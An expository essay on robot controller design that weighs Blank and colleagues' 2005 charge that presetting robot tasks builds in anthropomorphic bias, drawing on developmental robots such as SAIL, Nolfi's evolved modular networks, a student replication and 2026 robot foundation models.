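# Task-specified and developmental design of robot controllers, and the charge of anthropomorphic bias

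## Robot controllers and the two ways of designing them

A robot controller is the program or neural network that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. Designers usually start with a particular job, such as following a corridor or folding a shirt, and write or train a controller to do it. Researchers in developmental robotics, a smaller field that took shape around 2000, instead write a general learning process without specifying any jobs in advance. They run it on the robot, which develops its behaviour from its own experience.

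In *Bringing up robot*, Blank, Kumar and colleagues (2005) turned this contrast into a criticism of the usual practice. They argued that designing a robot for a task people choose inherently brings human concepts and assumptions about human bodies into a machine whose senses and body are nothing like ours, a problem they called anthropomorphic bias. How far the criticism is justified depends on what counts as choosing a task, which requires first explaining what controllers are and where they come from.

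### Controllers and how people obtain them

At each moment $t$ the controller receives a list of numbers from the sensors, $x_t$, and returns a list of numbers for the motors, $a_t$:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t)$$

Here $\pi$ is the controller (often called a policy) and $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside it, such as the connection weights of a neural network. In a small example from Blank and colleagues, a simulated wheeled robot has 16 sonar sensors, which measure distance by echo, so $x_t$ holds 16 numbers. The output $a_t$ holds two numbers, one for driving forward or back and one for turning. A network with eight hidden units connects the input to the output.

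The oldest way to get a controller is to write it by hand. Blank and colleagues, for example, wrote a program that made a robot follow the wall on its left at a distance of 0.7 to 1.0 times the robot's diameter. Anyone can read the rules in such a program, but the engineer has to foresee every situation they must cover.

Imitation replaces the rules with examples. A teacher who can already do the task supplies pairs of sensor readings and correct commands $a_t^*$, and training adjusts $\theta$ to shrink the mismatch, typically

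$$\min_\theta \sum_t \lVert \pi_\theta(x_t) - a_t^* \rVert^2$$

The wall-following program was one such teacher. It drove the robot for ten runs of 20,000 steps each, and the researchers trained networks on the recordings. A person with a joystick can also be the teacher.

Reinforcement learning does not require correct answers. The robot tries actions, and after each one it receives a number, the reward $r_t$, from a rule that someone has to write. Training adjusts $\theta$ to maximise the expected total reward, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t\right]$. Researchers call the reward extrinsic if it measures progress on a particular task, such as metres walked or cups stacked, and intrinsic if it comes from the robot's own learning or experience.

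Artificial evolution works on whole controllers at once. A computer generates a population of controllers with random values of $\theta$. In each of many generations, it runs every controller, scores it with a fitness function, and copies the better ones with small random changes. The experimenter writes the fitness function but may still be surprised by the controllers that evolve.

### Task-oriented design

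Blank and colleagues define task-oriented design as starting from the goal of having a robot carry out tasks that people specify, such as going to a given location, identifying an object or picking one up. The designer can then work top-down or bottom-up. A top-down designer writes the computations that accomplish the task, using techniques such as dead reckoning (estimating position from the robot's own movements), combining readings from several sensors, or symbolic logic. A bottom-up designer builds simpler components and lets the overall behaviour emerge from their interaction, but usually still takes the task as given. The paper's bottom-up examples are subsumption architectures (layers of simple behaviours that run side by side, with higher layers overriding lower ones), supervised learning and evolutionary computation. It omits reinforcement learning, which clearly belongs on the list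 when the reward is extrinsic.

This category is broader than it may seem. It can include *learned* controllers, because being *task-oriented* depends on who decided what the controller is for, and when, rather than on how $\theta$ got its values. The wall-following network learned its weights, but people chose wall-following as its task, wrote the teacher, laid out the room and decided how to score its performance. Blank and colleagues describe their own first experiments as task-oriented and teacher-driven, a stopgap until the rest of their architecture exists.

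### Developmental design

The best-known statement of the developmental alternative is *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals* (Weng, McClelland and colleagues, *Science*, 2001), which describes two recipes for building a robot. In the manual recipe, an engineer starts with a task they understand, designs a representation for it, writes a program that uses the representation, and runs it. Machine learning, in which sensor data adjust the representation's parameters during the run, still falls under this recipe. In the autonomous recipe, the engineer designs a body suited to its environment, such as land or water, writes a "developmental program", and switches the robot on. People then raise the robot by interacting with it in real time.

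Weng and Zhang, in *Developmental Robots*, compress the difference into two formulas. Let $H$ be the human developer, $E_c$ the conditions in which the robot will work, $T$ the task and $A$ the finished agent. Manual development is

$$A = H(E_c, T)$$

and autonomous development is

$$A(0) = H(E_c)$$

where $A(0)$ is the robot at the moment of switching on. The developer knows roughly where the robot will live, and has no $T$ to work from.

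The *Science* article also has a table of five properties that developmental programs have and traditional ones lack:

- the program is not specific to a task;
- the programmer does not know the tasks;
- the program generates its own representation of a task unknown to the programmer;
- the robot learns online, as animals do, while it acts;
- the learning is open-ended, with later skills resting on earlier ones.

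Much of this follows from the missing $T$. A programmer who doesn't know the task can't write a program specific to it or design a representation for it, so the program has to generate its own representation. Online learning distinguishes the two approaches less clearly. Weng and Zhang acknowledge that a manually developed agent may keep adjusting its parameters after its release, so a robot that learns on the job is not developmental for that reason alone.

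The two research groups also use the same name for different aims. Weng and colleagues want a program written without knowledge of the tasks, which human teachers bring later, and the program may be specific to a robot "species". Blank and colleagues want an unsupervised, unscheduled process in which nobody supplies a task and the system generates its own motivation. They also want the same architecture to work equally well on a fixed arm, a wheeled robot or a legged one. Developmental design in the broad sense covers both, since the designer provides a general learning process that runs on the robot and produces behaviours nobody listed in advance. But the difference matters for the charge of bias, because a human teacher has tasks in mind.

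### SAIL and Darwin V

Developmental robotics has had two aims from the start. *Developmental robotics* (Lungarella, Metta and colleagues, 2003) describes how researchers use robots to test models from developmental psychology and neuroscience, and borrow from those sciences to build better robots. The two early prototypes in the *Science* article each served a different aim.

Darwin V, which Nikolaus Almassy, Gerald Edelman and Olaf Sporns described in 1998, was a scientific model built to give a concrete example of how a device's behaviour and surroundings set the connection strengths in simulated neural circuits. Weng and colleagues report that, by interacting with real objects, it developed the ability to recognise an object regardless of its position.

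Weng's group at Michigan State University had an engineering purpose for SAIL: they wanted a robot that could form its own representations in human surroundings its programmers had never modelled. Weng and Zhang describe a human-sized machine on a wheeled base, with a six-joint arm, two cameras, a microphone, four pressure sensors on its torso and 28 touch sensors elsewhere. It had some built-in reflexes. To teach it to navigate, a person pushed it along the hallways of the engineering building. Force sensors measured the push and the wheels moved in proportion, which paired each camera image with a suitable movement.

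The developmental program stored these pairs in a tree, which it updated about ten times a second. The tree grouped images coarsely near the root and more finely towards the leaves. At each branch, the program computed the image features that best separated situations requiring different movements. It thus learned to ignore features irrelevant to steering, such as changes of lighting, without a programmer having to name them. When SAIL drove alone, the program searched the tree for the stored examples closest to the current image and issued the movement paired with them. After four trips the teacher began to let go, pushing SAIL only where necessary. After about ten trips, SAIL could navigate the hallways by vision alone.

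SAIL learned spoken commands in a similar way. The trainer said a phrase and pressed the sensor linked to the movement it should produce. Later the trainer let SAIL act and pressed its "good" or "bad" button, a form of reinforcement learning in which the trainer supplies the reward. After 15 to 30 minutes with one trainer, SAIL responded correctly to about 90% of commands; "hand close" had the lowest rate, at 80%. According to Weng in Technology Review (2003), SAIL could name a new toy aloud after three or four practice runs, and could sort familiar toys into boxes already labelled "small" and "large".

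The developers reported these results themselves, and Weng and Zhang describe no trial of a task-specific controller in the same corridors. The ten trips show that a program with no built-in concept of a hallway can learn to steer along one, but they don't show whether it steers better than a purpose-built controller.

### Where a designer's choices enter

The designer still has many decisions to make after removing $T$ from the formula. A designer's choices can affect a controller at seven points, in developmental robots as well as task-oriented ones.

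1. Sensor encoding. The designer settles which measurements reach the controller, and in what form. Weng (2003), in *Autonomous Mental Development*, gives the example of a face detector whose inputs are skin colour and the position of a region. Before any learning starts, someone has decided what a face looks like.

2. Internal representation. In an example from Weng and Hwang, in *From Neural Networks to the Brain*, a programmer decides that a navigating robot needs the concept "location" and reserves a set of nodes for it, each standing for a different place. The programmer may leave open which node goes with which place, but the concept itself stays put.

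3. Division into sub-behaviours. A designer may split a job into wandering, avoiding and approaching, and rank them. Even the developmental architecture that Blank and colleagues propose has a built-in bottom level of reflexes for wandering and avoiding obstacles, which later levels override.

4. Reward. With SAIL the reward is in the trainer's hand. In Darwin VII, a later robot in the Darwin line, the designers put it into the objects. Edelman (2007) explains that steel blocks with high electrical conductance had a "good taste" and set off an appetitive response when the robot gripped them. The striped blocks tasted good because the experimenters had arbitrarily built them that way.

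5. Training data. Selection matters here as well as content. When Blank and colleagues trained ten networks on the wall-following recordings directly, only two of the ten passed the test. They trained another ten through a filter that dropped repeated situations and rehearsed the moments of change, and eight passed.

6. Environment. For their second experiment the same researchers gave different stretches of the simulated walls different colours, to make it easier for the robot to tell one part of its world from another.

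7. Final test. The wall-follower's score was the sum of its left-hand sonar distances over 1,000 steps, lower being better, and a robot that got stuck against a wall failed outright. A robot that had learned to roam the middle of the room would have scored badly on this measure, however much it had learned.

### How engineers specify a robot foundation model

The most ambitious controllers of 2026 are robot foundation models, large networks trained on data from many robot tasks and usually instructed in ordinary language. Most are vision-language-action models, which *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) defines as models that take in images, language and the robot's own state and produce physical actions. Builders commonly start with a vision-language model, a network already trained on pictures and text from the web, and train it further on robot data. *HOST* (2026) credits RT-2, a 2023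 model, with bringing visual and semantic concepts from the web into robot control in this way.

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, document a current example in detail. The robotics company Physical Intelligence built π0.7 with about five billion parameters. The model receives up to four camera views with some recent history, the positions of the robot's joints, and a prompt. It returns a chunk of 50 successive motor commands, and the robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before moving on to a newly computed chunk. The training objective is

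$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t}, C_t)\right]$$

The objective is to make the recorded actions $a$ in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ as probable as possible, given the recent observations $o$ and the prompt $C_t$. The $T$ in the subscript is a length of time, not a task. This is imitation again, with the prompt as an extra input.

People state what they want in the prompt. It can include the overall task in words ("peel vegetables"), the next subtask ("pick up the peeler"), the length of the episode, a quality score from 1 to 5, a flag for mistakes, and a note on whether the commands control the joints or the position of the hand. Sometimes it also includes generated pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later. Human annotators supply the quality scores and mistake flags for the training episodes. These episodes include clumsy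 demonstrations and outright failures, and without labels the model would blend good and bad technique. When the robot is at work, the operators ask for quality 5 and no mistakes.

Ai and colleagues train on demonstrations from many kinds of robot, corrections by human operators, first-person video of people doing tasks, material from the web, and recordings of earlier models acting on their own. Those recordings do not make the design developmental, because they come from evaluation runs and from training on jobs that people had chosen, such as folding laundry and making espresso. Other builders follow much the same pattern. *LA4VLA* (2026) describes the typical training example as a recorded trajectory together with an instruction that states the goal. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports that LingBot-VLA was trained on around 20,000 hours of data from nine types of two-armed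 robot, then tested on 100 tasks on each of four platforms, after 130 further training episodes per task.

By the 2005 definition, this is task-oriented design on a very large scale. People choose the tasks, word them, act out many of them and grade the results. Nobody designs the internal representation by hand, though it starts from a network trained on human pictures and text. The classification is less clear under the five-property table. π0.7 is not specific to one task, and its builders can't know every instruction a later user will give it. A person can talk it through an unfamiliar job, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, one step at a time. But it does not learn while it acts. To make the robot do the new job on its own, Ai and colleagues use the record of the coaching in another round of training.

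## The argument that preset tasks carry an anthropomorphic bias

Blank and colleagues trace the anthropomorphic bias they criticise to early robots that moved blocks. Researchers modelled the task on a child playing with blocks, treated stacking as a symbolic planning problem, and used a robot with an arm and a gripper. The bias was deliberate, because the researchers wanted to model human intelligence. Blank and colleagues object that the symbols in such a plan rest on assumptions about human bodies and concepts, which may not suit a robot's body or experience.

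### The argument step by step

They don't number their premises, but the reasoning comes to this:

1. People state robot tasks in abstract concepts, which assume a world already divided into places, objects and actions.
2. Those concepts rest on human bodies and human experience.
3. A robot senses and moves differently, so it cannot easily share them.
4. An engineer who designs a robot for the task builds the concepts into its architecture.
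5. Engineers should therefore not set tasks in advance, and should let behaviour grow out of a general learning process.

The claim that robots sense and move differently from humans needs little defence. The wheeled robot in Blank and colleagues' first experiment perceives a room as 16 echo distances and can only drive and turn. They also assert, without argument, the more contentious claim that human concepts depend on human bodies. They say only that the resulting assumptions "may be inappropriate" for a robot.

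The fourth step is plausible for handwritten programs. A block-stacking planner needs a symbol for each block, a rule for deciding when one block is on top of another, and sensor processing that supplies both, so the program takes on the task's vocabulary. This is much less clear for a network that learns from examples or from a score, where the task's vocabulary may appear only in the teacher or the scoring rule.

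The conclusion also depends on an assumption that Blank and colleagues leave unstated, that an engineer cannot preset a robot's task without also building in human concepts. If a robot can form its own concepts while people still choose its task, the advice against preset tasks doesn't follow, even if human concepts suit robots as badly as the argument claims. I think this assumption is the weakest part of the argument, and most of the experimental evidence bears on it.

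Blank and colleagues give a second reason for avoiding preset tasks. Even a robot with a humanlike body and senses might not be able to start with an abstract task, because it would first have to solve many problems of basic control. This argument is about difficulty, so it would hold even if human concepts suited robots perfectly.

### How the bias differs from anthropomorphism and from designer bias

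Anthropomorphism usually means describing something that isn't human as if it had human traits, as when an owner calls a robot vacuum cleaner stubborn. Anthropomorphic bias is in a machine's design, and it can be there even if nobody describes the machine in mental terms. The wall-following program that served as a teacher in 2005 contains no description of the robot as humanlike, but "follow the wall on the left" is a person's way of dividing up a room.

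Blank and colleagues describe their planned motivation system in terms of comfort, boredom and overexcitement, which they themselves call "anthropomorphic notions". The system would track how well the robot predicts what will happen next. It would push the robot towards something less familiar when prediction becomes too easy, and back to familiar ground when the situation seems chaotic. Removing the emotional words from this description would not change the mechanism.

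Designer bias is broader than anthropomorphic bias and covers every human choice that shapes what a robot learns. Blank and colleagues set their network's learning rate to 0.2 and gave their training filter room for 100 examples. Those numbers affect the result, but they don't come from the human experience of having hands. Researchers in evolutionary robotics have also worried about designer bias. Nolfi (1996), in *Using emergent modularity to develop control systems for mobile robots*, cites Cliff, Harvey and Husbands for the advice that evolution should work on the lowest-level building blocks possible, such as single connection weights, to prevent the designer from making undesirable choices.

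To show that a developmental robot has an anthropomorphic bias, a critic must show that its designer's choices import human concepts or assumptions about human bodies. Showing that the designer made choices is not enough, because that is true of every robot.

### Brooks and the observer's vocabulary

The complaint predates 2005. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that traditional AI approached intelligence from the top down, through thought and reason, which people know about only through introspection. An engineer working this way copies an impression of how the human mind works, and that impression may be wrong even about humans. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) abandoned the usual division into modules that pass representations to one another. He built mobile robots out of parallel "activity producers", each connected directly to the world through perception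 and action, and reported that the robots operated without supervision in ordinary offices.

Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, granted that a creature can get surprisingly far without concepts if its perception is tuned to the properties its tasks depend on, but he thought there was a limit. Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, later disputed how Brooks's work had been described, arguing that Brooks's robots contain as much or as little representation as traditional systems and that their real novelty is the lack of central control. On that reading, a designer can discard the central model of the world and still decide how to divide up the robot's behaviour.

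Nolfi objected to that decision. Engineers who followed Brooks usually broke a job down into basic behaviours such as "approach" and "avoid", then designed a mechanism to choose among them. Nolfi pointed out that these words describe a robot from the outside. He borrowed Sharkey and Heemskerk's distinction between distal and proximal descriptions of behaviour. A distal description uses an observer's words for the outcome of a whole sequence of movements, while a proximal description lists how the robot responds to each state of its sensors.

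A little notation shows why the two can come apart. Let $w_t$ be the state of the robot's body and surroundings at time $t$. The robot senses part of it, acts, and thereby changes it:

$$x_t = h(w_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(x_t), \qquad w_{t+1} = f(w_t, a_t)$$

The proximal description is $\pi$ alone. The distal description summarises the path that $\pi$, $h$ and $f$ produce together, so it also depends on the sensors, the body and the room. A very simple $\pi$ can produce a path that looks complicated, and a single word for the path may not correspond to anything in particular inside $\pi$.

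The terms "proximal" and "distal" come from psychology. Keijzer (1998), in *Some Armchair Worries about Wheeled Behavior*, traces them to Fritz Heider, who in the 1920s distinguished an organism's near environment from its far one, and to Egon Brunswik, who built a theory of behaviour on the distinction. Brunswik observed that animals reach the same distal result by different proximal means each time. Small flatworms crawl on thousands of beating hairs and leeches loop along on two suckers, but an observer describes both as moving forward.

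People also describe their own behaviour distally. Keijzer recounts an experiment by Vallacher and Wegner in which volunteers drank coffee and then said what they had been doing. Those with an ordinary cup tended to give answers like "promoting my caffeine habit". Those with a cup weighing about half a kilogram gave answers like "lifting a cup to my lips".

This complicates the 2005 argument. The words people use to set tasks don't match the muscle commands of a human body either, so a mismatch between a task's wording and the controller's workings isn't unique to robots. Finding this mismatch in a robot shows that an observer's vocabulary is a poor guide to how a controller works inside, but showing that the vocabulary's human origin causes the mismatch requires further evidence.

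### The experiments of 2005

Blank and colleagues support their architecture with two experiments, and interpret both as signs that robots divide up the world in ways a person would not. In the first, the wall-following test, filtering the training examples raised the number of successful networks from two to eight out of ten.

The filter addresses a weakness called catastrophic forgetting. A robot crossing an open floor gets a long run of nearly identical sonar readings. A network trained on them in sequence adjusts itself to open floor and loses what it had learned about corners. Blank and colleagues named their remedy a governor, after the device that regulates the fuel supply of a steam engine. At each step it looks at 18 numbers:

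$$v_t = (s_1, \ldots, s_{16}, m_1, m_2)$$

The vector $v_t$ contains the 16 sonar readings and the teacher's two motor commands. The governor compares recent values of $v_t$ with a set of stored patterns, each representing a category. If the situation fits the current category, the governor discards the example. If the category changes, it saves the example in a buffer of 100, dropping the oldest when the buffer is full. It adds a new category only when an unfamiliar pattern persists, so a single noisy reading won't create one. The network then trains repeatedly on the buffer.

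The successful governed networks had a mean score of 686, where lower is better, against 711 for the teacher, a difference that Blank and colleagues say is not statistically significant. The two ungoverned networks that avoided getting stuck against a wall did so by circling within one of the two rooms, and averaged 1,241. The governor helped, since the difference in the number of successes is unlikely to be due to chance (two-sided Fisher's exact test, p-value of about 0.02).

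The evidence about bias comes from the number of categories the governor formed, which averaged 87 in a small world of two connected rooms. Blank and colleagues were surprised that so many would be useful in such a simple place, and concluded that human intuitions are probably the wrong level at which to describe a robot's world.

The number 87 is weak evidence for that conclusion because, as they acknowledge, the count depends heavily on the governor's settings. They add that the chosen settings gave the most robust results in related experiments, which is some evidence that fine categories help, but they don't report those experiments. The categories also include the teacher's motor commands, so the governor treats two places with similar sonar readings as less alike if the teacher turns sharply in one and drives straight in the other. The 87 categories therefore partly reflect how a program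 written by people divides up the task of following a wall.

Nobody ran a governor with human categories such as "open floor", "wall on the left", "corner" and "doorway", so the experiment can't show that the robot's own categories are better than a person's. Nobody trained a network on the same recordings in random order either, which might have prevented the forgetting without any categories. A person walking around the same two rooms might name four or five kinds of place, but their legs and balance would respond to many more situations. Comparing the robot's 87 categories with the number of names therefore compares a proximal description of a robot with a distal description by a human.

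The second experiment avoids one of these difficulties. The robot wandered for 5,000 steps under a built-in obstacle-avoiding reflex, recording sonar readings and camera images of 900 numbers each. The researchers then trained two self-organising maps on these recordings, one for each sense, without using any teacher's commands. A self-organising map is a grid of cells, each holding a typical pattern, in which neighbouring cells come to hold similar patterns. The best-matching cells on the two 20-by-15 grids compactly summarise what the robot currently perceives.

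Next, the researchers drove the robot by hand from a starting corner to two destinations, ten times each. At one the robot faced a yellow stretch of wall, and at the other it faced a corner with red on one side and blue on the other. A network then learned to output the driver's movement from the map summaries of the current situation and the destination, without the raw sensor readings. In the paths that Blank and colleagues plot, the robot reaches whichever destination it was given, including when they changed its starting direction and added 10% noise to its sensors. They give no overall success rate.

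The maps supplied the format of the goals, which Blank and colleagues call protogoals, but the researchers chose the goals. Both experiments therefore gave the robot a task, although Blank and colleagues say the motives should ideally have come from the robot.

Blank and colleagues again say that the robot organises its experience very differently from anything a person would design, but I'm less sure. On the way to the coloured corner, the camera map's activity falls mostly in two regions, one for each leg of the trip round the obstacle in the middle of the room. That is roughly how a person would describe the route. When the robot arrives, the activity jumps to a distant part of the map, which is harder to explain, and they leave this for further study.

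### Nolfi's comparison of five networks

Nolfi had run a more direct test nine years earlier at the National Research Council in Rome. He evolved controllers for a Khepera, a wheeled robot 55 millimetres across with a small gripper. The robot had to clear five paper-covered cylinders from a walled arena of 60 by 35 centimetres by picking each one up and dropping it over the wall. The controller's seven inputs came from six infrared sensors at the front and a light barrier that detected whether the gripper held anything. Its four outputs set the speeds of the two wheels and triggered the pick-up and release routines.

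The task is harder than it looks. With an empty gripper the robot should approach cylinders and avoid walls, and with a full one it should do the opposite, though only one input in seven has changed. Walls and cylinders also look much alike to infrared sensors except from a few positions. Nolfi compared five networks:

- a plain network connecting inputs directly to outputs;
- the same with a hidden layer of four units;
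- a recurrent network, which feeds two extra outputs back in as inputs and so has a little memory;
- a modular network divided by the designer, with one module in control when the gripper is empty and another when it is full;
- an "emergent modular" network, in which evolution decides how to divide the work.

In the emergent version each of the four outputs has two competing modules. Module $k$ for output $j$ proposes a value $o_{jk}$ and also computes a selector value $s_{jk}$, and whichever module has the higher selector value controls the output at that moment:

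$$a_j = o_{jk^*}, \qquad k^* = \arg\max_{k \in \{1,2\}} s_{jk}$$

Evolution sets the weights for the proposals and the selectors together. Nolfi fixed the number of available modules, their internal form and how they compete, but left open which modules the robot would use and for what.

Nolfi ran evolution ten times for each network, with 100 controllers per generation for 1,000 generations. Each controller had 15 trials of 200 actions. The best 20 in each generation each produced five copies with small random changes. In simulation, the emergent modular network performed better than the others from early on until about generation 500. Nolfi compared the networks statistically every 100 generations, and reports that the emergent modular network's advantage over all four others was significant at generation 199. By the end, every network except the plain one had reached a high level of performance.

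The gap was larger on the physical robot. Nolfi took the best final controller from each of the ten runs and gave it 5,000 steps to clear the arena without an error, such as hitting a wall or trying to grip one. Seven of the ten emergent modular controllers succeeded. Only one or two succeeded for each of the other networks, including the one he had divided himself.

He gives no significance test for this part. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.02 for seven against one and about 0.07 for seven against two. All four alternatives did badly, so the emergent network probably has a real advantage. But the comparison that matters here, between the division chosen by the designer and the one that evolved, rests on ten controllers of each kind.

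Nolfi then found that none of the successful controllers had divided the work by behaviour, with one module for approaching, for example, and another for avoiding. One of the best controllers used a single module each for the left wheel, the pick-up and the release, and switched between two modules only for the right wheel. It used both of those modules in every phase an observer might name: searching, carrying, and approaching or avoiding a cylinder or a wall.

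A proximal description explained the switching better. Nolfi charted the controller's response to 14,400 situations, covering every combination of 180 orientations to an object, 20 distances, two kinds of object, and a full or empty gripper. One of the right-wheel modules took control and drove the wheel backwards when an object was roughly in front of the robot and within about 30 millimetres. Its zone of control was much larger for walls than for cylinders. In other controllers too, the modules usually switched where the robot had to respond very differently to very similar sensor readings.

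Nolfi gives two reasons why evolution did not reproduce the observer's categories. First, behaviours with different names mostly need the same responses. A robot that can't yet tell whether it faces a wall or a cylinder should do the same thing whether its gripper is full or empty, so separate modules for the two cases would each have to learn mostly the same responses. Second, dividing the task into named behaviours moves the difficulty to choosing between them. "Avoid a wall" and "approach a cylinder" are each easy to build, but the robot would need a mechanism that can always tell walls from cylinders, and its sensors can't do this from most positions.

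These reasons support the fourth step of the 2005 argument better than anything in the 2005 experiments does. They explain how a sensible human division can make a robot's job harder, in terms of what its sensors can detect. Nolfi says the claim may apply only, or mainly, to neural networks of the kind he used, which have to produce sharp changes of response from smooth weighted sums.

### The student replication

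Seven years later, two undergraduates, Olsen and Fowles (2003), suspected that the comparison had been uneven. In *Giving Nolfi a Fair Fight*, they counted the adjustable weights in the five networks, in the order listed above, as 32, 52, 60, 64 and 128. The most successful network had twice as many weights as the next largest, so it isn't obvious how much of its success came from being free to divide the task and how much from its size.

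They repeated the experiment in simulation with three networks of similar size: Nolfi's emergent modular network (128 weights), a network with a single hidden layer of ten units (124 weights), and an Elman network (116 weights). The Elman network is recurrent, and its whole hidden layer feeds back into itself at the next step. This gives the controller much more memory than Nolfi's recurrent network had, and a robot with memory can look at an object from several angles before treating it as a wall or a cylinder.

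The emergent modular network quickly produced a workable strategy, as it had for Nolfi. Its robots followed the wall until they gripped a cylinder, then spun on the spot until they detected a wall to lunge at. Throughout the experiment, robots with the hidden-layer network drove forward and grabbed whatever they bumped into. The Elman network did best in the long run. Its evolved controllers regularly scored between 11 and 17 points, though some relied partly on an unrealistic feature of the simulated gripper.

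Olsen and Fowles acknowledge faults in their software. After about 70 generations, all the scores would suddenly drop to zero for reasons they never found, so they had about 75 usable generations, compared with Nolfi's 1,000. The Elman run also crashed after 11 generations and had to restart from what they suspected was a poor set of controllers. They had no physical robot, and they used a laser scanner in place of the infrared sensors. I would not put much weight on the size of the Elman network's lead.

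The replication weakens one explanation of Nolfi's result. A network without modules outperformed the modular one while using fewer weights, so dividing the task isn't the only way to cope with similar readings that need different responses. Olsen and Fowles also point out that a large enough ordinary network could do anything the emergent modular one can. They suggest that the modular network's advantage is that evolution finds good weights for it more easily, because even random versions sometimes show useful behaviour such as crude wall-following.

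Like Nolfi, they observed that modules did not match named behaviours one-to-one. An observer could clearly see two phases in their modular robots' behaviour, finding a cylinder and getting rid of it, but the modules controlling the right wheel switched within both phases.

Olsen and Fowles didn't rerun the network that Nolfi had divided by hand. So the comparison most relevant to human bias, between a division made by a person and one that evolved, still comes from a single experiment, in which one network had twice as many weights as the other.

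### When the robot's categories match human ones

Modules do sometimes correspond to named behaviours. In *Emergence of functional modularity in robots*, Calabretta, Nolfi and colleagues (1998) again simulated the evolution of robots with a complex task, but this time modules arose by duplicating existing genetic material, which Nolfi had suggested trying in the earlier paper. Adding modules step by step in this way could match particular behaviours to particular parts of the network.

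No engineer imposed the match, so it does not show that engineers should divide controllers by named behaviours, though it does rule out the claim that an observer's categories never correspond to anything inside an evolved controller. Whether they correspond seems to depend on how the modules arise. Nolfi's original networks had all eight modules from the first generation, whereas a copy that starts out identical to a working module can take over part of its job.

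Oates, Schmill and Cohen (2000), in *A Method for Clustering the Experiences of a Mobile Robot*, had a physical Pioneer robot sort its own experiences without specifying the groups in advance. Each experience was a set of sensor readings over time. When the robot drove past an object on its left, for example, the object's position in the camera image traced a characteristic curve until the object dropped out of view. Driving past faster gives the same curve in less time. The program therefore stretched or compressed the recordings to align them as closely as possible, measured the area remaining between the curves, and grouped the recordings with the smallest differences.

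The groups resembled the ones people would make. Oates and colleagues say that the robot's models "correlate surprisingly well with human models of the environment". Blank and colleagues cite this work as an example of a robot extracting information from its own sensors, in the same paragraph where they present their 87 categories as a warning against anthropomorphic bias. They do not discuss the agreement with human judgement, which is stated in the paper's full title.

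The design of the trials, rather than the robot, may explain the agreement. Schmill and Cohen (1999) describe a set of Pioneer recordings that the group collected for this kind of clustering. In these specially designed trials, the robot passed objects, pushed them and crashed into walls. People had already divided the experiences into kinds when they planned the trials, so a good clustering method would be likely to find those kinds again. A robot left to wander might have produced recordings that fall into less familiar groups.

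Another, less suspicious explanation is that passing an object and pushing it have different physical consequences, which both a person and a Pioneer can detect. Human concepts reflect human bodies, but they also reflect a world that robots share. Where that world has sharp divisions, very different sensors may detect the same ones. If so, the premise that robots cannot easily share human concepts is true of some concepts but not others, and researchers would have to test it case by case.

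Other researchers had practical reasons for wanting robots to form their own categories, whether or not these matched human ones. Cohen, Oates and colleagues (2001), in *Robot Baby 2001*, claimed that programs can learn meaningful representations, although skilled engineers almost always design these representations. Grollman, Jenkins and Wood (2006), in *Discovering Natural Kinds of Robot Sensory Experiences in Unstructured Environments*, criticised the search for human categories such as corners and doors in a robot's sensor readings, and derived categories from the raw data instead. Both projects depart from preset representations, but neither rules out giving robots preset tasks.

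### From preset representations to preset tasks

The strongest evidence for the 2005 argument comes from an experiment by Nolfi in which the task was thoroughly preset. Nolfi decided that the robot should clear an arena. He scored it on the number of cylinders it removed, with a smaller reward for picking one up. He even arranged its training experiences. Robots rarely came across a second cylinder while carrying the first, so they never learned to avoid it. Nolfi tried penalizing them for failing to avoid it but found that more practice worked better, so he had the simulator put a new cylinder in front of the robot after each pick-up.

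All the networks faced the same task, and he left open only how it was divided into parts. His results therefore count against presetting the representation. If anything, they support preset tasks, because a robot with a human task and a human scoring rule developed an internal organisation that no human had designed. Likewise, if the 87 categories in the wall-following experiment really are alien to human thinking, they arose in a robot that was learning a task people had chosen for it.

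Keijzer's account of distal behaviour helps to explain how a task can be stated in human terms without dictating how the robot performs it. Distal descriptions pick out what stays the same while the means vary. "Get the cylinders out of the arena" specifies a result in human vocabulary but leaves open the proximal details, such as which wheel should turn when. The bias enters when the engineer also specifies the means in that vocabulary, with an "approach" module, an "avoid" module and a switch between them.

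A defender of the 2005 argument could reply that a preset task affects the robot's representation even when nobody designs that representation. The score determines which distinctions are worth learning, and Nolfi's modules treat walls and cylinders differently because he rewarded robots that did. I think this is right, and it means that a task-trained robot's categories are never wholly its own. But the influence here is milder than the premises describe. The robot learned the distinction in terms of its own infrared readings and movements, and only as far as it needed to. It lacks anything the score didn't require, which may become a handicap when the task changes.

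A task can also depend on a distinction that the robot cannot make. A person can tell walls from cylinders at a glance, but Nolfi's robot could do so only from a few positions and had to move until it reached one. If the two had looked identical to the robot from every position, evolution could not have solved the task, and the fault would have come from the designer's relying on human eyesight. That would be anthropomorphic bias in the task itself, but it could be fixed with a better sensor or a different task, without giving up tasks altogether.

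The best reason Blank and colleagues give for doing without tasks is that they want to find out what range of tasks a robot could learn, given a particular learning process and architecture. People who choose tasks in advance can only find out whether the robot can do the things they thought of. That would be a good reason to run a robot without a task for a while even if robots and people had exactly the same concepts.

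A direct test of the argument's final step would train some robots on a preset task, let identical robots with the same learning method develop without one, and then compare the two groups on jobs new to both. None of these experiments makes that comparison. The second experiment from 2005 comes closest. Its maps formed while the robot wandered without a task, and they later guided it along routes that people had chosen. But Blank and colleagues did not train a second pair of maps on the routes themselves, so the results don't show whether forming the maps without a task made them any better.

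## Assumptions about the robot's body

A robot that wanders without a task still depends on what its designers assumed about its body. In the second 2005 experiment, the researchers built one map for the sonar and another for the camera because they already knew which numbers came from which sensor. Other designers assume a body plan, or assume that a robot should reach for a cup the way a person does.

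Developmental roboticists disagreed early on about how far to avoid assumptions about the robot's body. Blank and colleagues wanted one architecture for arms, wheels and legs. Weng and colleagues thought a developmental program should suit a particular body, just as human genes evolved to make good use of the human body.

Neither group had tested its position. Blank and colleagues ran both experiments on one simulated robot, a Pioneer, and described consistent results across several platforms as a long-term goal. Weng and colleagues argued from biology, but one of their examples counts against their position. Researchers had connected the optic nerves of young ferrets to the auditory pathway. The auditory cortex gradually took on a representation normally found in the visual cortex, and the animals learned to do visual tasks with it. So at least part of a ferret's developmental program works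 with both visual and auditory signals.
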